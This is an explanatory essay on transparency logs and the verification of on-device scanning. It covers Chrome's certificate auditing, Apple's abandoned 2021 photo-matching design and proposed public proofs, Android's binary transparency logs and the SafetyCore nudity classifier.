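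Chrome audits a sample of one connection in 10,000. Chris Thompson, who works on the system, gave Lehmkuhl (2024) that figure in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* and agreed that most users would make few audits or none. The sampling had caught a log called Sabre 2025h1 missing its deadline. Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, pointed out that because most people visit the same popular sites, the privacy protection was weaker than Google had calculated, and a partial fingerprint might leave only two plausible certificates. DeBlasio accepted the criticism, said it ruled out raising the sampling rate under the current scheme, and added that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack", though it works for spotting accidental faults in logs.

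Treitz proved that auditing, unlike gossip, can remove the need to trust the log. The proof covers what a system can detect in principle and does not include a sampling rate. Google is also an awkward choice of auditor because it operates several of the logs.

### Witnesses in 2026

Witnesses could prevent split views without collecting anyone's browsing history, but they arrived long after browsers had set their rules. The policies Treitz surveyed require timestamps from approved logs but not witness signatures. An early witness network, OmniWitness, covered logs for Go, Sigsum and Android, among others. According to transparency.dev, its volunteers struggled to keep the software and the list of logs up to date, so Google's TrustFabric team moved to dedicated devices.

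Much of the witness network is still experimental. Google lists development and staging witnesses and is still preparing a production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of bugs and says that no one is paged if the machine fails. Sigsum is further along and already includes witness signatures in each proof of logging, according to Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum*.

The web may get witnesses through a new kind of certificate. Quantum-resistant signatures are large, and certificates that carry several would slow connections. In February 2026 Google said that Chrome would rely instead on Merkle Tree Certificates. According to transparency.dev, a certificate authority adds the certificate's details to its own log and signs a checkpoint, then collects signatures from witnesses and from mirrors, which keep copies of the log. The finished certificate contains an inclusion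 proof and those signatures, so the browser can check that the certificate is in the log without asking anyone, which removes the privacy objection to inclusion checks.

The scheme was still a draft standard in July 2026, when Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues published the latest version of *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) invited organisations to apply from that month to have their signing services included in Chrome, but only for testing.

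### The odds for a single phone

Suppose an attacker shows a false record to n users, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it to someone who would recognise the fraud. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The figures below are illustrative. The lowest reporting rate corresponds to Chrome's sampling rate if each victim makes one connection.

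| Share of users who report (p) | 1 phone attacked | 10 phones | 300 phones | 10,000 phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

An attack as large as the one that used DigiNotar's certificates would almost certainly be detected even at Chrome's rate, but an attack on 300 people would probably go unnoticed. Repeated attacks are easier to detect because each new victim is another person who might report. If an attacker picked one new person each week and 1% of people reported, the chance of discovery within a year would be about 41%. That might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but not an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

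The formula assumes that victims report independently and that their reports get through. An attacker could choose people who have turned reporting off, or block the reports. On a phone, the suspect may be the maker, which also supplies the reporting software and runs the server that receives the reports. Kucherenko and colleagues describe the same circularity in messaging systems.

For a malicious classifier sent to one phone, n is 1 and the chance of detection is p. A 95% chance of detection would require phones to report 95% of the updates they receive, which defeats the purpose of sampling. The phone can avoid the problem by refusing any file that lacks an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. Its existing software has to make this check, because the new version might skip it. If enough witnesses are honest, the protection does not depend on how many phones the attacker picks.

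## Apple's 2021 photo-matching plan and proofs about a secret target list

A log with enough honest witnesses can show that every phone received the same file, but not what the file tells the phones to look for. In August 2021, Apple announced a system whose targets had to stay secret. iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library, with a list of known images of child sexual abuse, and Apple would report accounts with many matches. Holding such images is a crime in many countries, so nobody could publish them for inspection. Publishing a readable list of their hashes would also have let collectors find out which of their images Apple could recognise.

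Apple proposed several checks so that people could trust the secret target list without reading it. Security researchers found them inadequate, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. In January 2023, three researchers published proofs that would have let the public verify much more.

### A list the phone carries but cannot read

Apple could not hash the images itself because, according to its *Security Threat Model Review* (Apple, 2021), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold them. NCMEC and similar bodies abroad would instead send Apple hashes made with NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that Apple designed to give a photo the same value after it is resized, cropped or turned black and white. NeuralHash is not a classifier, so it can't detect new images.

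The comparison relied on private set intersection, which lets two parties find what their private lists have in common without revealing anything else (Decentralized Thoughts, *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System*, 2021). In Apple's version, only Apple would learn the result.

The arithmetic uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points, or multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the result. Below, G is a fixed public point, and H(y) is the point that a public function assigns to the hash value y. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol, which in simplified form runs as follows.

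1. Apple picks a secret number α and publishes L = αG.
2. For each listed image, with hash value y, Apple calculates P = αH(y) and puts it in a table, in one of two cells that public functions of y determine. It fills the unused cells with random points and ships the table to every phone inside the operating system.
3. When the owner uploads a photo with hash value z, the phone reads the two cells where z would be. For each cell it picks random numbers β and γ and calculates Q = βH(z) + γG and S = βP + γL.
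4. The phone locks a package with a key made from S and sends it to Apple together with Q. Apple calls the result a safety voucher.
5. Apple calculates αQ, which is βαH(z) + γL. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(z), so αQ equals S and the package opens. Otherwise αQ is useless as a key.

The phone does not have α, so it can't distinguish a real entry from a random point or a match from a miss. If it could, a collector could load images one at a time and see which ones were on Apple's list.

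Opening the package would not by itself show Apple the photo. The package would contain a small copy of the photo, encrypted with a key unique to the account, and one share of that key. Apple could work out the key only after collecting about 30 shares. A few shares would reveal nothing about it, just as a single point does not determine a straight line. Phones would also send some fake matches with no usable share, so that Apple could not count an account's real matches until they reached that threshold.

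Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* criticised this last feature. Apple never said how much uncertainty the fake matches would create. Apple's method of filling the table also leaves out a few entries, and the missing ones can change when Apple rebuilds the table. If the phone uploaded the same photo again after an update, a real match might fail the second time but a fake one would always succeed, so Apple could tell them apart.

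Apple chose the threshold to make false reports rare. It found three false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's collection, and none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. It then assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and a photo library larger than any real customer's. At that rate, a library of five million photos would produce five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 would be well under one in a trillion if the errors were independent. But they might not be, because 40 nearly identical shots of one scene may all have the same hash value, so one false match could become 40.

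### What an owner could have confirmed

Apple's stated aim was that users should not have to trust Apple, any other single organisation, or any group of organisations under the same government.

Apple planned to ship the same list to every iPhone inside the signed operating system, never as a separate download, and said this made it impossible to give chosen users a different list, even under coercion. To let owners check, Apple promised to publish the list's root hash for each version in a support article and to display the root hash on the phone for comparison. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple gave no date for this.

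If the two values agreed, the owner would know that the phone reported the list Apple had announced. But a phone with doctored software could display the expected value anyway, a weakness Google's Pixel check shares. Apple replied that security researchers could inspect the software, as they do the rest of the system. The support article was also an ordinary web page with no append-only log or witnesses, so Apple could have edited an old value or shown some readers a different page, although outsiders who saved copies might have noticed.

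The root hash would change every time NCMEC added images, but a device's owner could not have told from the new value whether the added images all showed abuse or included a photograph of a protest.

The threshold was easier to check. Apple would publish it for each version, and the phone would split the key into shares, so Apple's servers could not quietly accept fewer shares. Lowering the threshold would have required a software update that researchers could inspect.

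Apple's main protection against unsuitable entries was to include a hash only if at least two child-safety organisations, in countries with different governments, had each supplied it. Apple acknowledged that an organisation might send a wrong image by mistake or under pressure, and reasoned that this requirement would exclude it. An owner could not have confirmed any of this, because the table shows roughly how many entries it has but not who supplied them.

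An outside auditor could have confirmed more. Each organisation would give the auditor a statement identifying the database it had sent to Apple. Apple would then prove, in a secure room on its premises, that it had built the table from the overlap between the databases without adding or removing anything. Bhowmick and colleagues required the protocol to let a trusted third party who knew the hashes certify the table. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor's findings. The audit could catch Apple adding a hash of its own, but the auditor would not see any images and so could not tell whether an organisation had labelled a political photo as abuse.

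The final safeguard was review by Apple's staff. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would run a second, secret perceptual hash on the small copies, and reviewers would look at them. A reviewer who saw a protest banner was supposed to report nothing. Apple argued that secretly adding to the list would therefore have no effect unless somebody also told the reviewers what to flag and forced them to comply. Owners would have had no way to check what the reviewers did.

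### The objections, and Apple's change of mind

Two months later, fourteen security and cryptography specialists published *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a long critique of scanning on people's own devices. They credited Apple with publishing its design and delaying the launch after researchers attacked NeuralHash, but concluded that Apple had not produced a trustworthy system.

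They objected that Apple itself would enforce the two-country rule. Apple could stop enforcing it everywhere or in one country, and it had given way to governments before, for example when it moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company. The rule could also fail even if Apple followed it exactly. They asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together, since it would have to either accept the list or redefine what counts as a separate jurisdiction.

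They also argued that such a system can't be both secret and accountable. If the law forbids anyone to publish the targets, outsiders can't see what the phone searches for, and any routine update could widen the search. They cited Green Dam, a program that China ordered onto new PCs from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for keywords such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported matches to the authorities.

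Apple had already addressed part of this in its review, where it promised to refuse every request to add other kinds of images to the list or to have its reviewers report them. It said auditors could confirm that the list contained no such images, but the promise about reviewers rested only on Apple's word.

On 18 August, within two weeks of Apple's announcement, the developer Asuhariet Yvgar reported finding NeuralHash hidden in iOS 14.3 and posted a version rebuilt in Python. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), another user then produced two different images with the same hash, and Apple said the extracted code was not the version it would use to detect abuse images. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who writes the blog Educated Guesswork, thought the episode changed little, because such attacks were predictable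 and Apple had some defences, though imperfect.

An attacker might use collisions to get an innocent person's photos flagged, which the second hash and the reviewers were meant to catch. Abelson and colleagues described a subtler attack. Someone could alter an abuse image until its hash matched that of a lawful picture, such as a photograph of the Tiananmen protests, and then get the altered image into the curators' collections. Two honest organisations could both list it, because it really is an abuse image. Apple's reviewers should still refuse to report people for having the Tiananmen photograph, but they would be looking at private pictures that nobody had a legitimate reason to search for.

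Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton, who had designed a system comparable to Apple's, were among the plan's sharpest critics. Their paper *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* examined how a messaging service could match perceptual hashes without reading people's messages. In August 2021 they warned in the *Washington Post* that a service could put a different database into a system like theirs without its users knowing.

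Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and gave up the plan 15 months later. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted Apple to detect abuse images in iCloud. He argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content would invite bulk surveillance and demands to search encrypted messages for other kinds. Critics had made much the same arguments in 2021, when Apple replied that it would refuse such demands. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, later counted the plan among Apple's big mistakes because it would have made it possible for governments to order many kinds of scanning.

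### Three proofs for a list nobody can read

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) use cryptography to support three public checks on a secret list. Their protocols let a service prove that named outside groups approved the list, prove that a particular lawful image is not on it, and eventually notify users whose photos matched by mistake. They say that technology alone can't fully establish trust in either the list or the software that uses it.

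They describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. Ecosyste.ms' *public-verification* lists their code as an accountability add-on for Apple's protocol, written in Go with BLS signatures and zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

The sketches below show how each check can work on Apple's table. They are simplified, use standard cryptography, and differ from the paper's own protocols. The sizes given for them are calculated, not measured.

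#### Approval by named groups

A BLS signature on a hash value y is the point xH(y), where x is the signer's secret number. Apple's table entries, αH(y), have the same form, so it is possible to hide the hash value and still check the signature.

1. A child-safety group looks at an image, calculates its hash value y, and gives Apple the signature xH(y).
2. Apple multiplies the signature by α and publishes the result, B = αxH(y), beside the table entry P = αH(y).
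3. Anyone can now check that B equals xP. They need only the group's public key and a pairing, an operation on certain curves that can compare two hidden multiples without revealing them.

The checker learns that the group approved the entry but doesn't learn y. To add a protest photo with hash value w that the group had never approved, Apple would need to publish αxH(w). Apple knows α, so it could divide that point by α to get xH(w), a valid signature from the group on w. Only someone with the group's secret number can make that signature.

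The empty cells need the same treatment, or Apple could hide an unapproved entry in a cell it claimed was filler. The groups could sign filler values that no photo can produce. If several groups must approve each entry, Apple can add their signatures together into one point. That point takes 48 bytes on a commonly used curve, so a table with a million cells would need about 48 megabytes of signatures. Apple's design used the P-256 curve, which does not support pairings, so this version would have required a different curve.

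This would have improved on Apple's audit because anyone who extracted the table from the operating system could run the check without being invited to Apple's premises. The approving groups would be public too. If Apple replaced a respected organisation with one that a government controlled, it would have to publish a new key, and people could object.

The proof shows that a group signed a hash, but not whether the group looked at the picture first. If a group signs NCMEC's whole file in bulk without looking, its signatures add no protection. A civil-liberties organisation might be the most sceptical reviewer available, but in the United States it can't legally hold the images. The most likely signers are therefore the organisations that supplied the list. Their signatures would prove that Apple had added nothing to it, but the organisations could still have added something themselves. Abelson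 and colleagues suggested a legal safe haven for auditors, like the one many countries give to organisations that compile such lists.

Even a careful group would approve the doctored image described earlier, because it would see a genuine abuse image and sign its hash. The group would have no reason to suspect that a photograph from Tiananmen Square had the same hash.

#### Showing that one photo is not on the list

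The doctored entry would show up if somebody asked Apple about the Tiananmen photograph directly. Anyone can find the two cells where the photograph's public hash value, z, would be, but without α they can't work out what an entry for z would look like.

1. Apple publishes V = αH(z), which is what the table would contain if the photo were on the list.
2. Apple must prove that V is honest, meaning that it used the same α as in L = αG. It picks a random number r and calculates rG and rH(z).
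3. Apple hashes all the public values so far, including rG and rH(z), to get a number c that it can't choose freely. It then publishes rG, rH(z) and s = r + cα.
4. The checker recomputes c, then confirms that sG equals rG + cL and that sH(z) equals rH(z) + cV. If Apple had used a different secret number for V, both equations could hold only by an absurdly lucky value of c. Because r is random, s does not reveal α.
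5. The checker compares V with the two cells. If neither contains V, the photo is not on the list.

In compact form, the proof is about 100 bytes. A press archive could request proofs for 10,000 politically sensitive photographs and receive about a megabyte of data, which anyone could check.

If a photo is on the list, Apple can't produce a valid V that differs from the entry, so it can only refuse to answer. A refusal would be strong evidence because accidental matches are rare. At the rate Apple measured, three false matches in 100 million photos, the chance that any of those 10,000 photographs matched an abuse image by accident would be about 1 in 3,300. At Apple's deliberately pessimistic rate, it would be about 1 in 100.

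Someone still has to think of the photo and choose the right version of it, because the proof covers only one hash value. A crop or heavily edited copy may have a different value, which a censor could list instead. Rescorla points out that small errors accumulate across NeuralHash's more than 200 layers of calculation, while Apple's matching requires values to agree exactly. Apple would therefore have to make the calculation consistent or list every value an image might produce. An archive would similarly need proofs for all the likely values of each photo.

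Apple also could not answer every question about whether an image is on the list, because a collector of abuse images could submit one and learn whether it was safe to share. Scheffler and colleagues limit the proof to lawful content, so the service, or someone it appoints, must judge which images qualify. A government that had banned the Tiananmen photograph might say it does not qualify.

#### Telling people about false matches

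In Apple's design, someone whose photos matched by mistake would never find out. Apple's reviewers would look at small copies of the photos, see that they were innocent and pass the case to engineers. Telling the owner immediately would have let people use their phones to test images against the list. Scheffler and colleagues propose "eventual" notification as a compromise between telling the owner immediately and never telling them.

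In a basic version using Apple's vouchers, the phone could keep Q and S for each voucher it sends. After a fixed period, perhaps a year, Apple would have to return αQ for each one, with a proof of the kind described above that it used the right α. If the phone finds that αQ equals S, the photo matched the list, and the owner can look at it to see whether it shows anything illegal. The replies would take roughly 2 megabytes for 10,000 photos.

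This basic version notifies people of correct matches as well as false ones. A collector who stayed below the threshold could upload a test image, wait a year, and learn whether it was on the list. Leaving out the correct matches would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide which matches were correct. If a government had forced Apple to search for a protest photo, Apple would presumably treat a match with it as correct and send no notice.

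Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem with a blocklist design that doesn't report users to anyone, so it can tell the phone the result immediately. The phone's owner also receives a signed record of who added the matching entry to the list, and can show it to a judge or journalist without the company's help. The design uses ordinary cryptographic hashes, which rule out deliberately crafted false matches but fail to match an image if even one pixel has changed.

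#### What the proofs leave out

These checks all apply to one particular table and don't help a phone that has a different one, so the table would still need a witnessed log. The proofs also don't cover the software that decides which photos to compare. Apple said its code compared only photos on their way to iCloud, and Abelson and colleagues replied that a small change would let it search photos the owner never meant to upload. That change would leave the list and every proof about it the same.

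### Why a classifier does not fit

The approval proof is powerful because a list has a countable number of entries. If the table has a million cells and outside groups have signed all of them, it has no room for an unapproved target. A classifier has no such entries to sign, so no group can approve the part of its weights that recognises nudity and then notice that another part recognises a flag.

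A group could instead test the whole classifier and sign its hash. The signature would mean only that the group found nothing wrong with the classifier on the photos it tried, which is a much weaker statement. Abelson and colleagues suggest showing auditors the training images too, but warn that an attacker could add specially made examples that look legitimate and still teach the model to react to something else.

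Proving that one photo is not a target is easier with a classifier than with a secret list, because the classifier's weights are on the phone. A researcher who extracts them can run the photo through the classifier and read the score without the company's help. But the researcher learns little about other photos from that score. If a hash value is not on Apple's list, no photo with that value can match, whatever it shows, but a classifier that doesn't flag one picture of a banned symbol may still flag a picture of the same symbol on a different wall.

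Notices of false matches also have a weaker basis when a model classifies photos instead of matching them to a list. With a list, a match is false if the owner's photo is not a copy of the listed image, and two people who could see both would nearly always agree. With a model, whether a beach photo counts as nudity depends on where someone drew the line, and the company can move it.

Apple's 2021 announcement included such a classifier. It would warn children before they sent or opened a sexually explicit picture in Messages, and parents of children under 13 could choose to be notified. Apple promised neither a published root hash nor an outside audit for the classifier's targets. It relied on limits on the response: adult accounts would never run the classifier, Apple would learn nothing, and a notification would go out only if the child continued after two warnings. Researchers could check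 those limits in the phone's code, and the limits would apply whatever the classifier had learned to recognise.

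## Android's public app log and the SafetyCore classifier

Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, can blur pictures that seem to contain nudity, much as Apple's Messages does. A separate Google service, SafetyCore, classifies the pictures. In 2021, Apple did not promise to publish a hash for its nudity classifier, but Google does offer something to check. Its help page for the service, *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, refers readers to transparency logs as evidence for its claims about the package.

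Anyone can read these logs and, with a computer, check an installed app against them. But the entries are hashes of app files, and the model that determines what counts as nudity probably reaches the phone as a separate file.

### Four logs

Google started with its own Pixel phones, in a log of system images that The Hacker News (2026) dates to October 2021. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, the log covers the Pixel 6 and newer models, and each entry holds a build's name and a hash representing the operating system. In 2024 Google added a log for system services, which are apps that run in the background. By November 2026 Google had sealed that log, so people can still read it but it takes no new entries.

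The largest expansion came in May 2026, when Google promised to log every production Android app it released after 1 May. It also opened another log for Mainline modules, the parts of Android it can update through its app store without replacing the whole system.

Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* leaves out pre-installed modules on the grounds that the Pixel log already covers them, which is true only for Pixels. Google encourages other phone makers to log their own system images. Until they do, owners of other brands can check Google's apps but not the operating system, and the app check is reliable only if the operating system supplies the right files.

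The log also leaves out apps from other developers. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* quotes Billy Lau, a Google security engineer, as saying the company is working on including them. Their absence matters for SafetyCore because Google intends to let other companies' apps use it.

### What an entry contains

Google gives a worked example for Google Play services, the background software that many other Android apps rely on. The entry for one of its files has four lines:

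```
66aa2d7b9752cdd61065b55c8e16739d8367fa18a0f1c8c84122369f86958f1a
SHA256(APK)
com.google.android.gms
260834035
```

The four lines are the file's hash, the type of hash, the package name and the version number. The hash type indicates that the hash covers the whole APK (Android app file), so any change to a classifier packed inside the APK also changes the hash.

Android often splits an app into several APKs and installs only the ones a particular phone needs, such as the English text or the graphics for its screen size. The phone in Google's example has eleven files for Play services. Each file has its own hash, but all eleven share a package name and version number, and a log entry has no line identifying its split.

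Two hashes for the same version are a sign of trouble in the Go log but normal in Google's app log, which weakens one of the simplest checks a monitor can make. If Google, or someone with access to both its signing system and its log, made a special SafetyCore file for a few hundred phones and logged it under the current version number, the entry would look like one more split. APKMirror's *What's new in Android System SafetyCore 1.0.915497766* (2026), a page in an unofficial archive of Android apps, lists three variants of a single release, with 27, 28 and 33 splits. A monitor would have to collect every split and then look for a logged hash that matched no known file.

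Google says that any attempt to ship a "one-off" version will be detectable. That is true if the file is missing from the log and somebody checks a phone that received it. If the file is in the log, its entry proves that Google published the hash but doesn't show whether the file is unusual.

The splits probably also explain why the first app log had reached about 1.8 million entries when Google replaced it in the third quarter of 2026. Even if it was open from 1 January to 30 September, it gained more than 6,500 entries a day on average. Google's server limits a single file to 200 mebibytes, and the first 1,714,861 entries fit into one file, so the whole log is at most about 220 megabytes. A researcher could download it in a few minutes and extract every line that mentions SafetyCore.

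The replacement log is a new Merkle tree with a new signing key, and the old entries stay in the archive. Google published the archive's final size and root hash, so anyone who saved an earlier checkpoint can still test the old log for tampering. But a monitor now has to follow the new log separately and detect when Google replaces it.

### Checking an installed app

Google's instructions for checking an app go roughly as follows:

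1. The owner turns on USB debugging, a setting meant for developers, and connects the phone to a computer that has Google's free tools.
2. The computer asks the phone where the app's files are and copies them.
3. One tool reads the package name and version number from the files, and another calculates the hash of each file.
4. The owner puts the four lines for one file into a text document and runs Google's verifier. The verifier uses the log's contents to work out whether that entry leads to the root hash in the checkpoint.
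5. The verifier prints OK or FAILURE, and the owner moves on to the next file.

Google also supplies a script, part of a tool named Uraniborg, that copies every app on the phone, runs the verifier and writes "true" or "false" beside each package. The script runs with one command, but the owner still needs the computer, the cable and the developer setting.

A "true" means that the log contains the file. A "false" is harder to interpret because the script checks every installed package, while the log covers only Google's and omits Google apps last updated before 1 May 2026. The alarming result is a "false" for a Google-signed app released after that date, and the owner has to know enough to pick it out of a list that may contain dozens of harmless "false" results.

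The phone does none of this itself, and Google's documentation describes no rule that makes Android refuse an app without an inclusion proof. A file with a valid signature and no log entry would therefore install as usual. An owner who never connects the phone to a computer has almost no chance of detecting a targeted file.

Like the Pixel check, this one relies on the phone to supply accurate data, though a little less, because the computer calculates the hash itself. Malicious software with full control of the phone could still keep a clean copy of the app and send that to the computer instead.

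### What Google vouches for

Under the claimant model, which sets out who makes a claim and who can check it, Google claims that each hash represents a specific version of an official Google app "meant for public consumption". Google says that anyone with a copy of the app can verify this. An outsider can verify that the hash matches, but only Google knows whether it meant to release the file.

Website certificates mostly avoid this problem because the domain owner can check what the issuing authority claims, but only Google can fully check the claims it makes about its own apps.

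Google keeps the process that writes to the log separate from the one that signs releases, so a thief would need more than the signing key to get a malicious app into the log. Lau told Help Net Security that no single employee has the access needed to publish an app without setting off these checks. Neither safeguard would stop Google from signing and logging a malicious file, whether by choice or because a government compelled it.

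The system services log can list packages that Google never meant to release. On 4 December 2025, while extending its release process, Google mistakenly published an entry for a test package. Google's *Errata* (2025) identifies the package as com.google.android.apps.internal.release.buster and says that, to the best of Google's knowledge, it never reached the public. The entry has index 39, which makes it the fortieth in the log because the numbering starts at zero.

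The evidence that nobody can hide a malicious log entry comes from saved checkpoints and consistency proofs. Entry 39, which Google cannot delete and presents as proof, is weaker evidence because Google had no wish to hide it after publishing a notice about it.

Google calls a log entry a "certificate of intent", yet entry 39 permanently records something Google did not intend. The word "internal" in the package name at least gives readers a reason to ask questions. If Google had made the same mistake under a real app's name, outsiders would have seen an ordinary entry with an unfamiliar hash.

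### Are there witnesses?

Dave Kleidermacher, a Google security executive who posts as davek, made the strongest case for the system in a May 2026 post. He argues that logging every update makes it infeasible to distribute a modified one secretly. He describes the log as "unmodifiable, independently witnessed" and says that any update sent to a phone must appear in it.

The second statement is a promise about Google's conduct, since the phone doesn't enforce it. The description of the log as witnessed conflicts with Google's documentation, which says that Google *plans* to connect the app log to a public network of witnesses. Google uses the same wording for the Mainline modules. Its instructions for checking an app still included that wording in November 2026, six months after Kleidermacher's post. In them, Google tells the owner to test an app against a "witnessed checkpoint" and then explains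 that it has yet to arrange the witnessing.

Kleidermacher may have had the older Pixel log in mind. Google says third parties continually check that log, and transparency.dev lists an Android log among those the OmniWitness network covered. For the app and module logs, though, Google's documentation gives no evidence that independent witnesses were signing checkpoints by November 2026. The replacement logs follow a shared specification, which may make it easier for outside witnesses to join.

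Unless people compare checkpoints, Google could show one owner a different version of the log without being detected, which is called a split view. Google's verifier takes both the checkpoint and the hashes from Google's own servers, so if Google served that owner's computer a version with an extra entry, the verifier would still print OK. Google's instructions don't tell owners to compare checkpoints with anyone else. Google does invite outsiders to monitor the log, and a university or newspaper could start saving checkpoints today without anyone's permission.

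Kleidermacher also argues that transparency for cloud services is "security theater" if a company doesn't extend it to the device, because compromised software on a phone can intercept or replace the cloud service it is supposed to contact. This is a good argument, and it also applies to the models that apps load. If a logged app loads an unlogged model, someone could replace the model without changing the app's log entry.

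### What SafetyCore does

Google introduced SafetyCore in October 2024 for phones with Android 9 or later and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. It has no screen or settings of its own. Many owners first noticed it in February 2025, when it appeared on their phones without warning. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* reported more than a billion installations and an average rating of 2.4 stars, and attributed the poor reviews mainly to how Google had installed it. Owners can remove it, though Kaspersky warned that a later update might bring it back.

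Other apps send SafetyCore a picture, and it returns a classification. Google Messages uses the result to blur a picture the user has received, or to ask for confirmation before the user sends one. When the feature began to reach users in April 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that adults had to turn it on, while it was on by default for teenagers and supervised accounts.

Some people suspected that SafetyCore did client-side scanning, which means checking content on a person's own device, before encryption or after decryption, to block or report it. Google denied this to The Hacker News and said that SafetyCore classifies content only when an app requests it, through a feature the user can switch off. The denial depends on a narrow definition of client-side scanning, because SafetyCore examines private pictures on the device and Messages puts a barrier in front of some of them. But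 the owner can tap through that barrier, and Google says that neither the pictures nor the results go to its servers.

GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android without SafetyCore, sided with Google on the main point. It said that SafetyCore cannot report anything to a service, has no direct access to the owner's data, and does nothing that an app couldn't already do with its own model. It added that closed-source apps can still be inspected, because the compiled code on the phone is fairly easy to read. But it regretted that Google had not openly released SafetyCore's source code or its models.

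Both parts of that view seem reasonable. A researcher can check SafetyCore's code and permissions to see whether it sends results anywhere, then use the log to help confirm that other people have the same code. This does not cover the apps that receive the classification. Messages needs internet access, and if Google ever wanted to report nude pictures, it would probably change Messages rather than SafetyCore. The app log also covers Messages, but it would not cover another company's app.

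### Four outputs without names

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model from a Pixel 6. They searched the service's files for the marker that identifies TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models on phones, and found an unencrypted model. They say encryption would have slowed them down but not stopped them, because someone with full control of a phone can capture a model as it loads into memory.

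The model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, and produces four numbers between 0 and 1. Guyomard and colleagues had no names for the four outputs, so they tested them with pictures. Explicit images raised some outputs above 0.5, while harmless images left all four below it. The last step of the calculation treats each output separately, so one picture can score highly on several. From this they concluded that the model assigns up to four labels to each picture.

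It is still unclear what each label stands for. The four might be different kinds or degrees of nudity. But explicit pictures raised only "some" outputs in the tests, so one of the labels might respond to something else, and a test that uses only explicit and harmless pictures would not reveal what. Neither Google's help page nor the four lines of a log entry would show what the labels mean.

Guyomard and colleagues also say that all Android devices share the same model, but they extracted it from one phone. People could test this by extracting the model from many phones and comparing hashes, or Google could log the model and have each phone check its own copy against the log.

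### How the model reaches the phone

The app log covers the model only if the model file comes inside the SafetyCore package. Guyomard and colleagues found the file among the service's "downloaded files", which suggests that it comes separately. The phrase most naturally means files that SafetyCore fetched after installation, although it could also refer to the package itself.

The size of the package also suggests that the model is not inside it. The ten SafetyCore releases that APKMirror received between March and June 2026 were each about 2 to 5 megabytes. Guyomard and colleagues say that the model's design resembles ResNet, a family of image classifiers, and that it stores each weight in one byte. ResNet-50, a widely used version, has about 25 million weights and would take up about 25 megabytes in that format. Smaller networks of this kind would fit in the package, so its size does not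 prove that the model is absent.

An outsider could check whether each release includes an unencrypted model by unpacking the logged files and searching them for the TensorFlow Lite marker. If the marker is missing, the model is either encrypted or reaches the phone another way.

Google has at least two other routes for delivering models. Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021) describes an open-source app that fetches data for Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android whose features handle sensitive information and have no direct internet access. The app offers an ordinary download, for which Google's example is "updated ML models", and Protected Download, which can check a file against a transparency log to ensure that it is an official Google resource.

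With an ordinary download, Google's server could send a different model to one targeted phone without changing the app log. With Protected Download, the phone could automatically check for an entry in a second log before using the file. How much this helps would depend on who can read that log and whether anyone witnesses it. The app log has no such automatic check, and it could not do the same job in its present form because the only hashes its entries allow are those of APKs.

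Neither the description of Private Compute Services nor Google's SafetyCore page names the route that SafetyCore uses. Google has been clearer about Gemini Nano, its general-purpose language model for phones. In *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, Zhang and Couque (2024) explain that AICore, the system service that runs the model, cannot reach the internet directly and has to request model downloads through Private Compute Services. Researchers can therefore read the code that fetches the model, but Zhang and Couque do not say whether those downloads use the log check. They also describe extra weights that adapt Gemini Nano to particular apps, and safety filters on its inputs and outputs. An update to any of these could change what the system looks for, so a complete record would have to cover all of them.

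### If SafetyCore gained a fifth category

Google has already extended its nudity warnings from images to videos. People found out because Google described the change in plain English in the Play Services release notes, which Android Authority reported on in October 2025. A video is a series of still pictures, so the change may not have needed a new model. Google had not yet opened its app log, and a log entry would have shown only a new hash and version number.

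Suppose an update secretly added a fifth category to the model, for pictures of a banned political symbol. What the app log showed would depend on how the change reached the phone.

| Change | Entry in the app log | How outsiders could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A model with five outputs, inside the SafetyCore package | New hash and version number | Compare the old and new model files |
| The same model, by ordinary download | None | Copy the model from a phone that received it |
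| The same model, by Protected Download | None, but the log used for downloads should have one | Compare the model files, if the new one is available |
| An existing output retrained to respond to the symbol as well | New hash only if the model is in the package | Test the model with the right pictures |
| Google Messages starts to report pictures that SafetyCore already flags | New hash for Messages, none for SafetyCore | Read the new code in Messages |

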